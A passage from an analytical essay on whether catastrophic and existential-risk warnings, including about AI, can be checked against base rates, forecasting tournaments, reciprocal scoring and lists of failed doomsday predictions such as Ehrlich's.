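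Judges who leaned the other way reached the opposite result. In *The Global Warming Alarm*, an unpublished manuscript, Green (2011) and the forecasting researcher Scott Armstrong examined 26 alarms about environmental catastrophes that experts, politicians and the media had endorsed. They found that none of the forecasts had been accurate, and that governments had acted on 23 of the alarms and done harm in 20 of those cases. They wrote the manuscript to predict that the alarm over global warming would turn out the same way.

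The statistician Andrew Gelman knew two of those cases well. In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013), he objects that Green and Armstrong coded the warning about radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, as wrong in direction, which would mean that radon saves lives. As far as he knew, scientists believed that radon caused several thousand extra cancers a year in the United States. Hansen and Tickner count it as a real risk. Green and Armstrong also coded the forecast about electrical wiring and cancer as wrong in direction. Gelman thought there was no effect, and Hansen and Tickner called the evidence on electromagnetic fields unsettled.

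Hansen and Tickner's list contains only warnings that somebody had already called false, so it can't show how often warnings in general are unfounded. The agency's earlier volume contains only cases in which people ignored early warnings of a real danger. The two collections can't support Hansen and Tickner's claim that unfounded alarms are rare compared with misses, because researchers chose both sets partly by how the cases had turned out.

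If unfounded alarms are that rare, that doesn't necessarily mean regulators are doing well. Under the cost-loss rule, when potential harms are large and precautions are cheap, regulators should often act on dangers that turn out not to exist. Hansen and Tickner suggest that regulators have focused on avoiding unnecessary action and so have missed more of the real dangers.

A fairer sample comes from a book by the sociologist Allan Mazur, which Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* reviews. Mazur took 31 health warnings from a list of public controversies between 1948 and 1971 that another researcher had compiled in the 1970s. He waited a generation for the evidence to accumulate, then judged 18 valid and 13 (42%) unfounded. The amount of publicity made no difference, but warnings were more often valid if they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than if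 they came from a government official or a campaign group, and if they appeared when no other health scares were in the news. With only 31 cases, these two patterns are rough guides, and Rachel Carson's warning about the pesticide DDT fitted neither. She wrote as a journalist, for readers who remembered other recent scares, yet Hansen and Tickner count DDT among the real risks.

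## Whether accuracy on near-term questions can stand in

Mazur could wait a generation to find out which health warnings had been valid, but nobody can do that for human extinction. Forecasting researchers have therefore proposed scoring people on questions that will soon have answers, then giving more weight to the most accurate people's views on questions that won't. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, recommends this for AI, with frequent tournaments about milestones six to 24 months away.

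The method has worked for world events. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, sponsored a tournament that identified the first superforecasters, people who forecast such events much better than others. Their skill would carry over to extinction only if it extended to very small probabilities and to a subject unlike any they have a track record on.

### Pooling small risks

Testing a forecast that a dam has a 1% chance of failing each year takes centuries with one dam, but only a year with a thousand. If someone correctly gives each of a thousand independent events a 1% chance, about ten should happen, and the number will be between 4 and 17 about 97% of the time. If none happens, that result is about 21,000 times more likely under a 0.01% chance than under a 1% chance.

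The events have to be independent. A thousand dams in one valley all face the same storms, so their survival may provide little more evidence than the survival of one. The events also have to test the same skill. An engineer's record on a thousand dams shows how well she judges dams, but it may be weak evidence of how well she judges AI.

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that skill on near-term questions carries over to forecasting AI extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they imagine a forecaster who is excellent at calling elections and announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year, which nobody should believe. They think AI extinction is similarly far from anything forecasters have been tested on. People have compared it to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents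 with mass deaths, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps estimate whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

The alien example exaggerates the problem, since people already have strong reasons to doubt that aliens will land. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that extinction from AI differs from other events only in degree. But a forecaster's record is weaker evidence the less the new question resembles the old ones, and nobody knows how much weaker it is for AI.

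### How many forecasts would reveal an inflated risk

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a track record can't show whether someone exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, predicting events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always states the true probability. G also knows it but never says less than 1%, and so can overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. They calculate that one would need about 100 million forecasts from each to be 95% sure that F would score better under the log score, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

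Those figures assume that F and G forecast different events, so luck in how the events turn out hides the small difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, they would tie on 99% of them, and only about 100,000 questions would be needed to show the difference under either score. About a thousand of those would concern events with a true chance below 1%, so a tournament limited to such events would need only about a thousand questions.

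That is still more questions than most people will ever answer, and smaller risks require even more. If a forecaster gives probabilities of one in 10,000 when the true probability is one in a million, it would take about 23,000 questions for the evidence against them to reach 10 to 1. So the objection holds in practice for human forecasters, though pooling weakens it for anyone who can answer thousands of questions.

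Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the log score also encourages inflated estimates. It severely penalizes giving almost no chance to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster may choose the top of their range. But a proper score rewards reporting the average of the range, weighted by likelihood. Someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million should say about 0.5%. That is half the higher figure and 5,000 times the lower one, but it is the correct probability given what they believe.

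### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most thorough attempt to connect accuracy on near-term questions with beliefs about extinction began with a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants forecast the risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Eighty were superforecasters, and the rest were mostly experts in particular dangers. They answered questions about the next few years and the rest of the century, and discussed them in teams, with rewards for persuasive arguments. The institute published the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023).

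| Median estimate for the period to 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| **At least 10% of humanity dies within five years** | 9% | 20% |
| **Human extinction from any cause** | 1% | 6% |
| **Human extinction caused by AI** | 0.38% | 3% |

The AI experts' and superforecasters' estimates in the last row also varied widely within each group. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less. A quarter of the superforecasters gave at least 1%, and another quarter gave a figure close to zero.

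Four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when results are unlikely to embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. If that explanation is right, near-term questions test people when they are most careful, and their answers about 2100 may be less disciplined. But the worried participants may have believed that the danger would come later, in which case the pattern doesn't count against them.

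### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute reviewed those 38 in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had expected much less AI progress than occurred. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
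|---|---|---|
| **Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics** | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| **Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects** | 7.2% | 25% |
| **Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts** | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| **Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025** | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Each row favours the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1. If the four outcomes were independent, together they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But the same advances in language models probably caused all four, so the combined evidence may be little stronger than that from a single row.

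The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but this made their forecasts more accurate only on AI.

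Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

The institute then tested whether accuracy on these questions correlated with beliefs about the risks up to 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, for both extinction and smaller catastrophes, so the results give little reason to trust one side more than the other.

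With only 38 questions and participants of such similar skill, the review could easily have missed a modest connection between near-term accuracy and long-range views. Even if it had found one, the asymmetry might have explained it, because people who expect little to change will score well on questions about unlikely events that don't happen and will also tend to give extinction a low probability. Their accuracy would then appear to support their long-range views, though both came from expecting little to change.

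The scores show signs of this. Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat a simple rule of predicting no change, or one of predicting that current trends would continue. The institute attributes this to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not occur or things that change slowly. On the unlikely events, the no-change rule had the same advantage that the reassurer has in every year the dam holds.

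Combining forecasts helped more than picking individual forecasters. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the rule that extended current trends.

Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, worried that short-range forecasters learn habits that mislead them over longer periods. For example, "things will change more slowly than you think" is good advice about next month but may mislead over the next thirty years. Forecasters with good short-range records also disagree with each other. Sempere's own group, Samotsvety, expected much more from AI than the superforecasters in the tournament did.

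There is little direct evidence about long-range skill. Sempere quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose earlier research found that experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years out. A later study by Tetlock and others found that experts forecasting slow-moving political changes 25 years ahead had a Brier score of 0.07. This good score may not reflect skill, because if the changes happened in only 8% of cases, someone who always said 8% would have scored about the same.

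### What the errors about AI imply for the risk

Superforecasters have continued to underestimate AI. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt had already found this in forecasts of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, machine learning researchers improved in the second year, but superforecasters didn't. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it too, but by less.

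*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) calls AI an anomaly because forecasting methods that work in other fields seem to fail there. In the summer of 2026, leading forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous math problems, that year, but it solved one. One such surprise is weak evidence, since one in 20 forecasts of 5% should come true, but by then AI had exceeded forecasters' expectations many times.

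Narayanan and Kapoor advised people who use estimates of AI risk to prefer the superforecasters' numbers, because earlier research had found experts less accurate in their own fields. Newer results suggest that the experts are more accurate, at least on AI progress. These results don't show that the experts are also right about the danger, because someone can correctly predict powerful AI and still be wrong about whether it will kill anyone.

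The two subjects are connected, though, because forecasters think fast progress is more dangerous. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* survey asked a panel of experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity. They gave separate answers for a world where AI remains a capable assistant in 2030 and one where it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

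| Catastrophe caused by AI | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| **By 2030** | 0.08% | 1% |
| **By 2050** | 1% | 5% |
| **By 2100** | 2% | 10% |

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at about 10% if AI progress is rapid and about 2% if it is slow. On learning that progress has been rapid, the forecaster should move the overall estimate toward 10%. Near-term results can therefore show that someone's estimate of the risk rests on a mistaken view of AI progress, but not whether 10% is the right number for a world of rapid progress.

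When the panel first met in 2025, the most common view among its superforecasters was that AI would be the most important technology of the decade. By mid-2026, their most common view was that AI would be the technology of the century, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

### Paying forecasters to predict one another

The tournament's organisers could not score forecasts for 2100, so they rewarded people for predicting each other's answers. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes the method. Organisers divide forecasters with strong records into two separate teams, then pay each person more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median. Because the results arrive within days, forecasters are not tempted to shade their forecasts in the hope of an earlier reward, a problem that Hoga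 and Lehmann found.

The method assumes that the easiest way to match careful people is to be careful too. To show how this assumption could fail, Karger and colleagues imagine three people who must say how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century. They would answer 0 if they did no work, 100 million after a quick search, and 500 million after serious modelling. If they win a prize only when all three agree, they could settle on any of these numbers, because once they agree, nobody would gain by changing their answer alone.

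Karger and colleagues rule out the low-effort answers by making three assumptions: at least one person always works hard, the others know this, and everyone expects people who work hard to reach the same number. Under these assumptions, the others also have to work hard if they want the prize.

In an experiment, Karger and colleagues randomly assigned people to reciprocal scoring, ordinary proper scoring or no reward for accuracy. All the questions had answers the researchers could check. The two scored groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the unrewarded group. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls the results promising but argues that the experiment was closer to scoring people against a substitute for the truth than to having two teams predict each other.

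In a second study, two teams of superforecasters estimated how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from Covid-19, and they largely agreed on which would help most. Nobody could check the estimates directly, because each policy was either adopted or not, but Karger and colleagues thought the ranking held up well in hindsight.

Agreement can also come from a shared mistake. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction, but expects the other team's median to be 0.4%. She will score best by saying 0.4%. If everyone on both teams thinks 5% and expects the others to say 0.4%, they will all say 0.4% and get the best possible score.

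Karger and colleagues answer that people with strong records are known to be well calibrated, so their teammates and rivals have no reason to expect them to be biased. This is a good answer for questions like those in the records, but for extinction it assumes that accuracy on short-range questions carries over, which the method needs to establish.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that more effort brings people closer to the truth only if there is useful evidence to find. They also point out that the tournament's medians are now public. Anyone who enters a similar tournament can start from those numbers and adjust them slightly, so later forecasts may agree more closely without being more accurate.

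In the earlier report that proposed these methods for existential risk, Karger and colleagues called reciprocal scores a "silver standard" and recommended trusting them only where they reduce noise or bias, or help predict things that people can check. They also suggested asking every long-range question twice, once about the event and once about the other team's forecast, so that researchers could eventually compare the two kinds of accuracy, though researchers will never be able to make that comparison for extinction.

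Forecasts about other people's opinions are also easy to misread. In 2025 the institute corrected its *Introducing LEAP* report after readers noticed that it had misdescribed a question that asked panellists to predict the panel's later judgement.

### Early questions that would divide the two sides

Near-term questions would be more useful if people concerned about a catastrophe and sceptics expected different answers. In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people to look for questions on which the two groups differed, and published the results as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. All 11 people in the concerned group were experts, and nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

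The concerned group began with a median estimate of 25% that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or an almost permanent collapse. The sceptics began at 0.10%. The groups ended at 20% and 0.12%, and many participants said their changes had nothing to do with the discussion. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they still disagreed.

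One of the best early questions was whether METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to shrink the gap between a typical pair of participants by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

Answers to near-term questions can move a concerned forecaster and a sceptic towards each other and still leave them far apart. In the institute's example of a fairly informative question, a concerned participant who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% considers an event with a 20% chance of happening. She would drop to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't, so the weighted average is still 25%. A sceptic who starts at 1% and considers a similar question would move to 3.4% or 0.4%.

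The groups agreed more about AI's abilities than about what would follow. Both gave roughly a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction or another severe outcome within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. Much of their dispute is therefore about timing and how society will respond, which tests of AI's abilities can't settle.

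Most of the study's questions will have answers in 2030. The institute says it does not know how much to trust a group about 2100 if that group proves right about AI in 2030.

### Conditional trees

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) searched more systematically for informative questions. They asked 21 experts and three superforecasters which events would change their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI, and which further events would matter if those happened. They turned the answers into 75 questions with clear rules for deciding the outcome.

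Eight skilled forecasters, nearly all superforecasters, then estimated how likely each event was and what they would think of the extinction risk if it did or didn't happen. The researchers used these estimates to calculate the value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects to learn from the answer. This value is low if the event is very unlikely, even if it would be dramatic, or if it would barely change the forecaster's estimate of the risk. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular questions on forecasting sites.

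The most informative question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and governments would fail to respond effectively. Forecasters would still learn only 6.3% as much from its answer as from knowing whether AI would cause extinction. For a popular question about when machines would match human intelligence, the figure was 0.14%.

The same asymmetry applies here because the most informative early events are often disasters themselves. They probably won't happen, and if they don't, forecasters will lower their estimates only slightly. The study was also small, and the eight forecasters who rated the questions were relatively sceptical about AI risk. The experts, who were more worried, put more value on questions about whether researchers had succeeded in making AI safe.

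Milestones short of disaster can also help. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that killed 100,000 people at 0.3%, or 1.5% if language models reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Researchers can find out whether a model passes the test, and so which estimate applies. They would need many years of observation to learn whether 1.5% is right.

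### AI forecasters

AI models can answer far more questions than people can. In July 2026 one matched superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasting test. In September the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard of disaster forecasts by four leading models and cited the models' short-range accuracy as a reason to take these forecasts seriously.

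The median model estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity was 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. Human experts had given 2% and 5% a few months earlier. The models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Forecasters can evidently be accurate on short-range questions and still differ widely in their estimates of long-range risk.

Researchers have begun to measure how well the models' skill carries over. According to Alexander, the institute found about a year earlier that AI models did significantly worse when forecasting what would happen if some other event occurred first. It is now testing them on Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can replay a game many times from the same point with one thing changed and count how often each outcome follows.

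The same approach could test forecasts of terminal catastrophes. Karger and colleagues had already suggested using simulated worlds to give people practice with probabilities below 1%. If a forecaster gave a civilisation a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying out, researchers could run the game 100,000 times and expect about 100 extinctions if the forecast was right. Because the extinctions would be simulated, researchers would still be there to score the forecast, but they would have to show that skill in the game carries over to the real world.

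## The argument that past predictions of doom have all failed

People who dismiss a warning of catastrophe often list earlier warnings that came to nothing and conclude that the new one will too. Few have checked anyone's forecasting scores. How much such a list proves depends on whether anyone could have recorded a warning that came true.

### A century of warnings

*Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, by the political scientist John Mueller (2026), begins after the First World War, when Britain's prime minister and many others declared that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. They had just seen armies use chemical weapons on a large scale, but armies hardly used them in the next war. H. G. Wells then wrote that the end of life was close, and the diplomat Joseph Grew thought a war with the Soviet Union was as certain as anything in the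 world. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau wrote that a nuclear world war was coming and that he did not believe anything could prevent it. Three years later, in the bestseller *The Fate of the Earth*, Jonathan Schell told readers they would soon have to choose between extinction and nuclear disarmament. Neither has happened. As each fear faded, Mueller argues, alarmists moved on to Japan, China, terrorism and now AI.

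In *The Doom Franchise* (2026), the computer scientist Ben Recht discusses two more warnings, both about population. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted mass starvation in the 1970s. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) supported similar fears with a computer model called World3. Recht thinks charts and simulations make such forecasts look more objective than they are. He says people who fear AI reason the same way, arguing that something is growing exponentially and that everyone will die if the growth continues.

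The argument is strongest as a claim about the people who give warnings. For a century, intelligent, well-informed people have sincerely predicted the ruin of civilisation, and it hasn't come. If such people predict ruin whether or not it is coming, a new prediction from them is as uninformative as the volcano cult's reassurances.

Mueller agrees with a *New York Times* editorial that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. If restraint is why there has been no nuclear war, some of the warnings he mocks may have been justified, and may even have helped prevent such a war.

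### Which failures count

Every prediction that humanity would die out by a date now past has been wrong. This would be true however great the danger was, because nobody would be left to count a correct one. The number of failed predictions mainly shows how many people made them. If a hundred preachers predict extinction on the same day and it doesn't happen, there are a hundred more failed predictions, but humanity has survived just one more day, which is only slight evidence that the risk was low.

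Famines and most wars leave witnesses, so a list of predictions about them could have included successes.

| Prediction | Would anyone have seen it come true? | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| **The next war will wipe out European civilisation** | Yes | The war came, but civilisation survived |
| **The Soviet Union will fight a future war with the West (Grew)** | Probably | No such war before it dissolved in 1991 |
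| **A nuclear world war is unavoidable (Morgenthau)** | Probably | No war, but he gave no date |
| **Humanity must soon disarm or die out (Schell)** | Not the extinction | Neither has happened |
| **Hundreds of millions will starve in the 1970s (Ehrlich)** | Yes | They did not |
| **Growth will reach the planet's limits within 100 years if trends continue (*The Limits to Growth*)** | Yes | The deadline is 2072 |

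Only Grew's and Ehrlich's predictions failed outright. The people who dreaded the next European war were wrong about chemical weapons and the end of civilisation, but the war did kill tens of millions. *The Limits to Growth* doesn't belong on a list of failures yet.

How badly Morgenthau's prediction failed depends on how likely he meant nuclear war was. Thirty years without one are strong evidence against someone who gave it a 95% chance in that time, but hardly any against someone who gave it a 1% chance each year. Listing both as failed doomsayers obscures this difference.

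Mueller finds today's alarmists more cagey than Morgenthau. He jokes that if they give AI a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade and everyone survives, they can claim to have been 90% right. They would have no grounds to boast, but they wouldn't be refuted either. Someone who saw no risk would have given survival a 100% chance and the alarmists gave it 90%, so the outcome would favour the first forecast by only about 1.1 to 1.

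Some predictions of a terminal catastrophe can fail before their date arrives. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues calculated that the human population would approach infinity on 13 November 2026, when people would be "squeezed to death" (Gibbs 2026, *Scientists Predicted Doomsday for November 13, 2026*). Their calculation required the population's growth rate to keep rising, but the rate peaked in the 1960s and then fell, so readers could reject the forecast decades before 2026.

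### The famines that did not come

Ehrlich's forecast is the best example for Mueller's and Recht's side, because it had a date and people would have survived to see it come true. Angry Bear's *Paul Ehrlich and me* (2026) describes reading Ehrlich's book in college, finding it persuasive, and coming to value such prophecies because people who live long enough can check them.

In 1970 Ehrlich predicted that 100 to 200 million people would starve to death each year for the next ten years. That is one to two billion deaths, at a time when the world had fewer than four billion people. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *The battle to feed humanity is over* (2026), major famines had killed 29.7 million people in the 1960s, so Ehrlich was predicting a toll 34 to 67 times as high. Major famines killed 1.1 million people in the 2010s.

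The improvement looks especially large when measured from the 1960s, because that decade includes the famine caused by China's Great Leap Forward, the deadliest in history. But the longer trend is similar. Famines commonly killed more than 10 million people per decade in the late 1800s and the first half of the 1900s, compared with one to two million now, according to figures quoted in Human Progress' *Famines kill far fewer people today than they did in the past*. Researchers at Our World in Data think catastrophic famines like those of the past are unlikely to return.

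Ehrlich named the decade in which his predictions would come true, and they did not. His defenders could say he was merely early, and the *New York Times* called his predictions "premature" in its obituary of him, but any failed forecast of something possible could be called premature.

The other excuse is that people heeded the warning. Ehrlich had ruled this out by writing that the deaths would come "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now", quoted in Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026). Forty years later, he said in Publishers Weekly's *PW Talks with Paul and Anne Ehrlich* that the green revolution, which spread high-yield crops, had succeeded more than he and his wife expected. According to Reason's *Paul Ehrlich*, he also admitted that many of the book's details and timings were wrong but considered the book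 correct overall.

Ehrlich also lost a 1980 bet with the economist Julian Simon that five raw materials would become more expensive over ten years. All five became cheaper, and he sent Simon a cheque for $576.07, according to the Washington Examiner's *The dark legacy of Paul Ehrlich's Population Bomb*.

Paul Ehrlich's false alarm also did harm. Dorling (2026) writes in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* that the Ehrlichs' work helped make contraception more widely available, but also encouraged mass sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China. Anyone who defends a warning as a low-risk precaution has to count harms like these.

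Ehrlich was right that the population would keep growing. It has more than doubled since 1968, but food production grew faster, and the disaster he expected did not happen. AI could likewise keep improving as fast as its critics fear without causing a catastrophe.

### How people compile the lists

Lists of failed predictions often mix different kinds of statement. Issues & Insights' *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026), an editorial, responds to a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. It quotes Greta Thunberg as warning in 2018 that climate change would wipe out humanity unless people stopped using fossil fuels within five years. The five years were a deadline for acting, so humanity's survival past 2023 didn't refute the warning. The editorial also quotes President Carter's 1977 warning that the world "could" use up its proven oil reserves by the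 end of the next decade. Of the old warnings it quotes, only Ehrlich's was a flat prediction of disaster by a certain date.

Patrick Grady's Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) is more careful, since it gives each forecast's date, wording and outcome. Most of its 37 entries predict powerful AI rather than disaster, but the site's address plays on the boy who cried wolf. Grady marks each entry "Open" or "Closed (falsified)". Under the Archive's *Methodology & scope*, he can close an entry only if events have falsified the forecast or the forecaster has retracted it.

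Grady's list has no category for forecasts that come true. In 1998, for example, Nick Bostrom argued for expecting superhuman AI by about 2033, and Grady lists this forecast as open. If it comes true, Grady will have to delete the entry or add a category.

An archive of failed forecasts has a failure rate of 100% whether experts got ten or 90 of their 100 dated forecasts wrong, so readers can't use it to estimate how often experts are wrong. Grady writes in the Archive's preface that his purpose is "neither ridicule nor vindication". His examples do show that eminent researchers have repeatedly expected powerful AI too soon. For instance, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and were 29 years too early.

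Some of Grady's verdicts are debatable. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" by 2000, and a forecast made with, say, 60% confidence should fail four times in ten. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years and that hospitals should stop training them. Grady objects that there are now more radiologists, which counts against Hinton's advice but doesn't show how well the software reads scans. Two other entries are Andrew Ng's forecast about "the near future" and a goal Mark Zuckerberg set for his company. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*, a similar list of 44 statements, acknowledges that neither is cleanly testable.

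A list of past panics can have the same flaw. Pessimists Archive collects newspaper clippings about old fears of new technology, and Ng praised it for documenting alarm over "many beneficial innovations", such as electricity, bicycles and radio. If a list includes only innovations that turned out to be beneficial, every alarm on it will look foolish. Many of those alarms were also about smaller dangers. Victorian doctors worried that rail travel caused madness, but nobody seems to have made a serious case that trains would end the world.

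The Center for Data Innovation's *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (2023) describes a cycle in which fear of a technology rises, peaks and declines as people become familiar with it. It advises policymakers to wait before regulating generative AI. But fear also declines when people have made a technology safer, so the cycle alone doesn't show that the fear was unfounded.

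The annual State of AI Report keeps a better kind of list, with every forecast it has made since 2018. By its publishers' count, 53% of the 59 forecasts graded so far came true. The publishers chose the questions and graded the answers themselves, but readers can see the hits as well as the misses.

Recht objects to crediting forecasters for correct predictions about AI. He calls scenarios such as *AI 2027* "design documents, not forecasts", because they describe what companies with trillions of dollars are trying to build. He is partly right, since money and effort can make a prediction come true. But companies often miss their own targets. Keenable's list includes six missed forecasts by Elon Musk, among them a million robotaxis by 2020. Someone who correctly predicts which targets companies will meet has shown some foresight, though only about technology.

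### Answering with the opposite examples

One reply is that many of the old warnings were right. The AI researcher Yann LeCun compared fears of AI to past fears of coffee. In *The doomers were right* (2025), algon33 answers that coffee houses were breeding grounds for revolution, as kings had feared, and argues that television and the internet damaged people's ability to read complex works.

A reader objected that this was cherry-picking too, and that one could as easily list predictions of the Rapture. The reader added that sceptics claim people tend to overestimate new threats, not that innovations never do harm, and that testing this claim requires an unbiased sample. Another reader pointed out that the essay's examples concern cultural decline and have little bearing on extinction. Both objections seem right, though the essay does show that critics sometimes call a warning false without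 checking it.

In a 2024 post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compared the coffee argument to reasoning that because someone once wrongly denied that halibut are fish, AI must be a fish. Everyone already knows that some fears have been groundless, so another example chosen for being groundless shouldn't change anyone's mind.

Alexander then noticed that he had liked a similar argument from his own side. The computer scientist Stuart Russell often tells how Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to make one. The story is a reason not to be absolutely certain that superintelligence is impossible, but it doesn't show how often experts are wrong when they call something impossible.

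Alexander answers the argument from past panics with counterexamples such as tobacco and leaded petrol, which people worried about too little. He argues that anyone who dismisses a warning as another panic must first show that panics are more common than neglected dangers. He thinks nobody has done this and that it may be impossible.

Alexander also mentions the Second World War and AIDS as cases where predictions of mass death came true. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, a reader said an acquaintance would answer that nobody had predicted either far enough ahead. Another reader proposed a narrower rule, that most threats don't materialise when the people announcing them stand to gain from being believed. That is a sensible reason to distrust a salesman, but less of a reason to distrust researchers who have little to gain from their warnings. The rule would also need evidence from a fair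 sample.

*Memetic Judo #1*, a forum post, calls the argument from failed prophecies valid but weak. Will Petillo's section of the post considers only warnings that many relevant experts supported, and finds that most were about real dangers that people averted. Petillo counts the warning about overpopulation as false, and those about ozone loss, climate change and nuclear war as true or probably true. It makes sense to separate scientists' warnings from preachers', but Petillo admits to listing these four cases from memory. The ozone warning is the best supported, because scientists measured the damage. It is harder to tell whether people averted nuclear war or it was unlikely all along.

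### The missing data

Even a complete list of the failed warnings that sceptics collect would fill only the false-alarm box in a four-box table like Finley's. Alexander's examples of tobacco and leaded petrol are closer to misses, and the ozone warning was a hit. Hardly anyone counts the fourth kind, harmless technologies that nobody warned about.

Warnings can be useful even if nearly all of them are false alarms. Suppose ten of 10,000 new technologies lead to catastrophe, and experts warn about half of those ten and 5% of the harmless ones. They will give about 505 warnings, and 99% will be false alarms. Yet a technology they warn about has a 1% chance of leading to catastrophe, compared with 0.1% for new technologies overall. If the experts warned about both kinds of technology equally often, 99.9% of their warnings would be false alarms and we would learn nothing from a warning. A list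 of false alarms would look much the same in both cases, so we also need to count the correct warnings and the technologies that drew no warning, both harmless and catastrophic.

*Please someone make a dataset of supposed cases of tech*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested spending up to $20,000 to collect past claims that a technology would cause societal catastrophe. For each claim, researchers would record whether the people building the technology shared the fear, and whether the reasoning could have withstood scrutiny at the time. Nobody seems to have published such a dataset. Mazur's sample of 31 health warnings is closer to the proposal than any list of famous failures, but it covers much smaller dangers.

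To avoid choosing cases by their outcome, researchers could collect every warning published in certain journals and newspapers in certain years, then find out what happened. For each warning, they would also need to record any probability or deadline it gave, and whether anyone would have survived if the warning had come true.

A commenter under the proposal named a failed prediction that such a dataset should include. In about 2005, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology expected machines that could build things molecule by molecule within roughly ten years. It warned of arms races and "grey goo", a swarm of self-copying machines, and wanted a single international body to control the technology. Some people who shared those fears now warn about AI. Grey goo might have left no witnesses, but the machines clearly hadn't arrived by 2015. Nanotechnology is a closer parallel to AI than coffee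 is, though AI has advanced quickly while molecular nanotechnology stalled.

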